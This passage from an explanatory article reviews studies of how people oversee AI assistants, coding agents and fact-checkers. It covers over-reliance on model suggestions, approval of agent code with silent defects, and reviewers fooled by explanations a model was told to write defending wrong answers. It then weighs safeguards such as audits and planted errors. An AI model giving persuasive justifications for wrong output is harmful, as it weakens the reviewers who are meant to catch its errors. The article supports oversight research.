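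On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the steps, so raters mostly reviewed its work and did less themselves than planned. Assisted raters also missed more unsafe robot plans. People working alone judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 84.9% with Gemini's steps and 81.2% with Claude's suggestions.

Shi and colleagues don't claim that the assistance caused these differences. Within each collection, different people took part in each condition, and it isn't clear from the records that they were assigned at random. The assisting models also had no web search, while the models in the comparison did on the factual and cultural questions, which may explain part of the 26-point drop in accuracy on the factual questions with Claude's suggestions. Still, less careful raters would probably have done worse on every kind of item. The assisted raters did worse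 where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as you would expect if they were following it.

### Approving faulty code

A reviewer can also rely too much on a passing test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants handed it in. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

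In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and in the rest it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had looked for problems. The next table follows the silent-defect tasks through the main route to a repair. (Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.)

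| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

The most common failure was checking something that had no bearing on the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" the code, wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In another five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

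Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap must be the time spent on the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants were nearly as confident when the defect remained as when it was gone, so an organization can't find out how good its reviewers are by asking how sure they feel.

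These were small tasks with planted defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate would be different with other defects. A citation, or a note that a checker has approved the text, can tempt reviewers of a revised report in the same way that a passing test does, and reviewers can't run a paragraph to see whether it works.

### Passages or explanations

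Many tools show reviewers something to help them check, and what they show makes a large difference. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support in an experiment with 162 members of the public. Participants judged 15 answers that a model had apparently extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, the researchers had replaced 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones.

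One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns of the table don't come from the researchers, who show the detection of wrong answers only in a graph. They follow from the averages, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. With $c$ for accuracy, $p$ for the share of answers accepted and $w$ for the share that were wrong, the miss rate is

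$$m = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{c-p}{w}\right)$$

| Support | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers passed (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 26 | 9 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 19 | 16 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 60 | 2 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and participants were about equally confident in all three groups. But people who read explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers, while those who read passages accepted about a fifth. This gap had little effect on overall accuracy because most of the answers were right.

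The study tested the explanations under harder conditions than a real checker would face. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The model sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. The 60% figure is therefore roughly what happens when a checker defends most of the errors it reviews. A checker that rejected most errors would leave fewer for people to miss, though its approval of the rest would probably be just as persuasive.

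Passages can also fall short, because a few paragraphs may not contain everything needed to judge a summary or a list. Irons and colleagues suspect that people tend to reject an answer when they can't confirm it. On these longer answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, but their lead over people with passages could be due to chance. Professionals who know the subject might rely less on the explanations than these participants did.

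### Readers who see a machine's fact check

Readers are the last people who can catch an error, and some platforms show them a machine's verdict directly. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some saw no fact checks, some saw fact checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw ones written by people, and some could choose whether to open ChatGPT's. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

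ChatGPT marked 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, marking three as true and four as false and giving no clear verdict on 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, a change small enough to be due to chance. The human fact checks presumably gave a clear and correct verdict far more often, so this difference doesn't show that readers prefer human fact-checkers.

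The effects of ChatGPT's mistakes were clearer. Belief in the true headlines that it wrongly marked false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the false headlines that it marked as unsure rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because readers took this to mean that the story might be true. Only six of the 40 headlines were in these two groups, but they account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. With so few headlines, the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

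People who chose to open ChatGPT's fact checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even those it had correctly marked false. They may have opened the checks because the headlines already seemed believable. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, and a current model with web search should wrongly reject fewer true headlines. The experiment is still good evidence that one false alarm can do harm even if no reviser changes the text.

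Later experiments with 705 participants used chatbots given different political leanings. The chatbots' fact checks changed people's trust in true and false headlines, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the reader's and even when its answer was wrong or inconclusive. Making a checker more persuasive is therefore risky unless it also becomes more accurate.

### Showing evidence and judging first

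Showing reviewers evidence instead of conclusions is the best-supported way to keep their judgment independent. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people shown passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as people shown explanations. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict.

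Reviewers took 7.6 seconds longer per answer with passages than with explanations. That adds about two hours for 1,000 claims, but is still three and a half hours less than with full articles. Passages also led people to reject more right answers. If 2% of the 1,000 claims were wrong and the rates in the table carried over, reviewers with passages would reject about 16 wrong claims and more than 150 right ones. Someone should therefore check the source again after a rejection, before anybody edits the text.

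The reviewer can also record a judgment before seeing the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen, and because the record can later be used to check how often reviewers changed their minds. In the complementarity study, people who saw no suggestions were right on far more of the items that Claude got wrong than people who saw them, which indirectly supports the recommendation. But the study didn't test whether people who commit to an answer first will keep it after seeing a confident model answer that contradicts theirs.

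Judging first takes the most time, because the reviewer has to work through every claim as if there were no checker. Somebody also has to settle the disagreements, and in that study at least 28% of the items would have needed this. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on the AI. Judging first is probably worthwhile only for claims, such as a dose or an accusation, where an error would do serious damage. Choosing claims by their consequences would also avoid the weakness of choosing them by the model's confidence.

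### Reviewing only the changes

A reviser can present its edits as a list of differences between the old and new versions, as programmers do with code. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge related edits together. They did not test this, so the argument for it depends on how the search and revision loop fails.

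In the earlier example, the checker flagged 67 of 1,000 claims. At the pace of the people with full articles, reading the source for each flagged claim would take about 50 minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for all 1,000. The list would also show needless edits and lost citations, which a reader of the finished report could easily overlook.

But a list of changes leaves out any error the checker missed. It can also make a partial repair look complete, as in the passage about Homer Simpson's fingers, where the wrong conclusion wouldn't appear on the list. A reviewer should therefore see the whole paragraph around each edit, along with the evidence for the edit. Even then, the edit reveals the checker's verdict, so the reviewer judges less independently than one who assesses the text before seeing the edit.

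### Audits and planted errors

Auditing a sample of 50 claims with passages would take just under half an hour at the speed Irons and colleagues measured. If 5% of the passed claims were wrong and the auditor caught 81% of the errors in the sample, as people with passages did, the audit would find at least one error 87% of the time. If only 1% were wrong, the figure would be 33%. An audit is therefore a good way to detect that a checker has become unreliable, but it repairs very few errors because most of the wrong claims are outside the sample.

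Human reviewers can miss errors too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, just as seeded errors are used to test a checking model. They suggest giving reviewers who miss the errors a break, a different task or more training.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that the effect of a visible failure fades quickly.

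The effect of telling reviewers what they missed may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognized the defect. Every participant saw the results, so the study can't separate the benefit of feedback from that of practice.

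Somebody has to create the planted errors, keep a record of them and remove every one before the text goes out. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who expect this might start rejecting anything doubtful, so they would miss fewer errors but reject more correct text.
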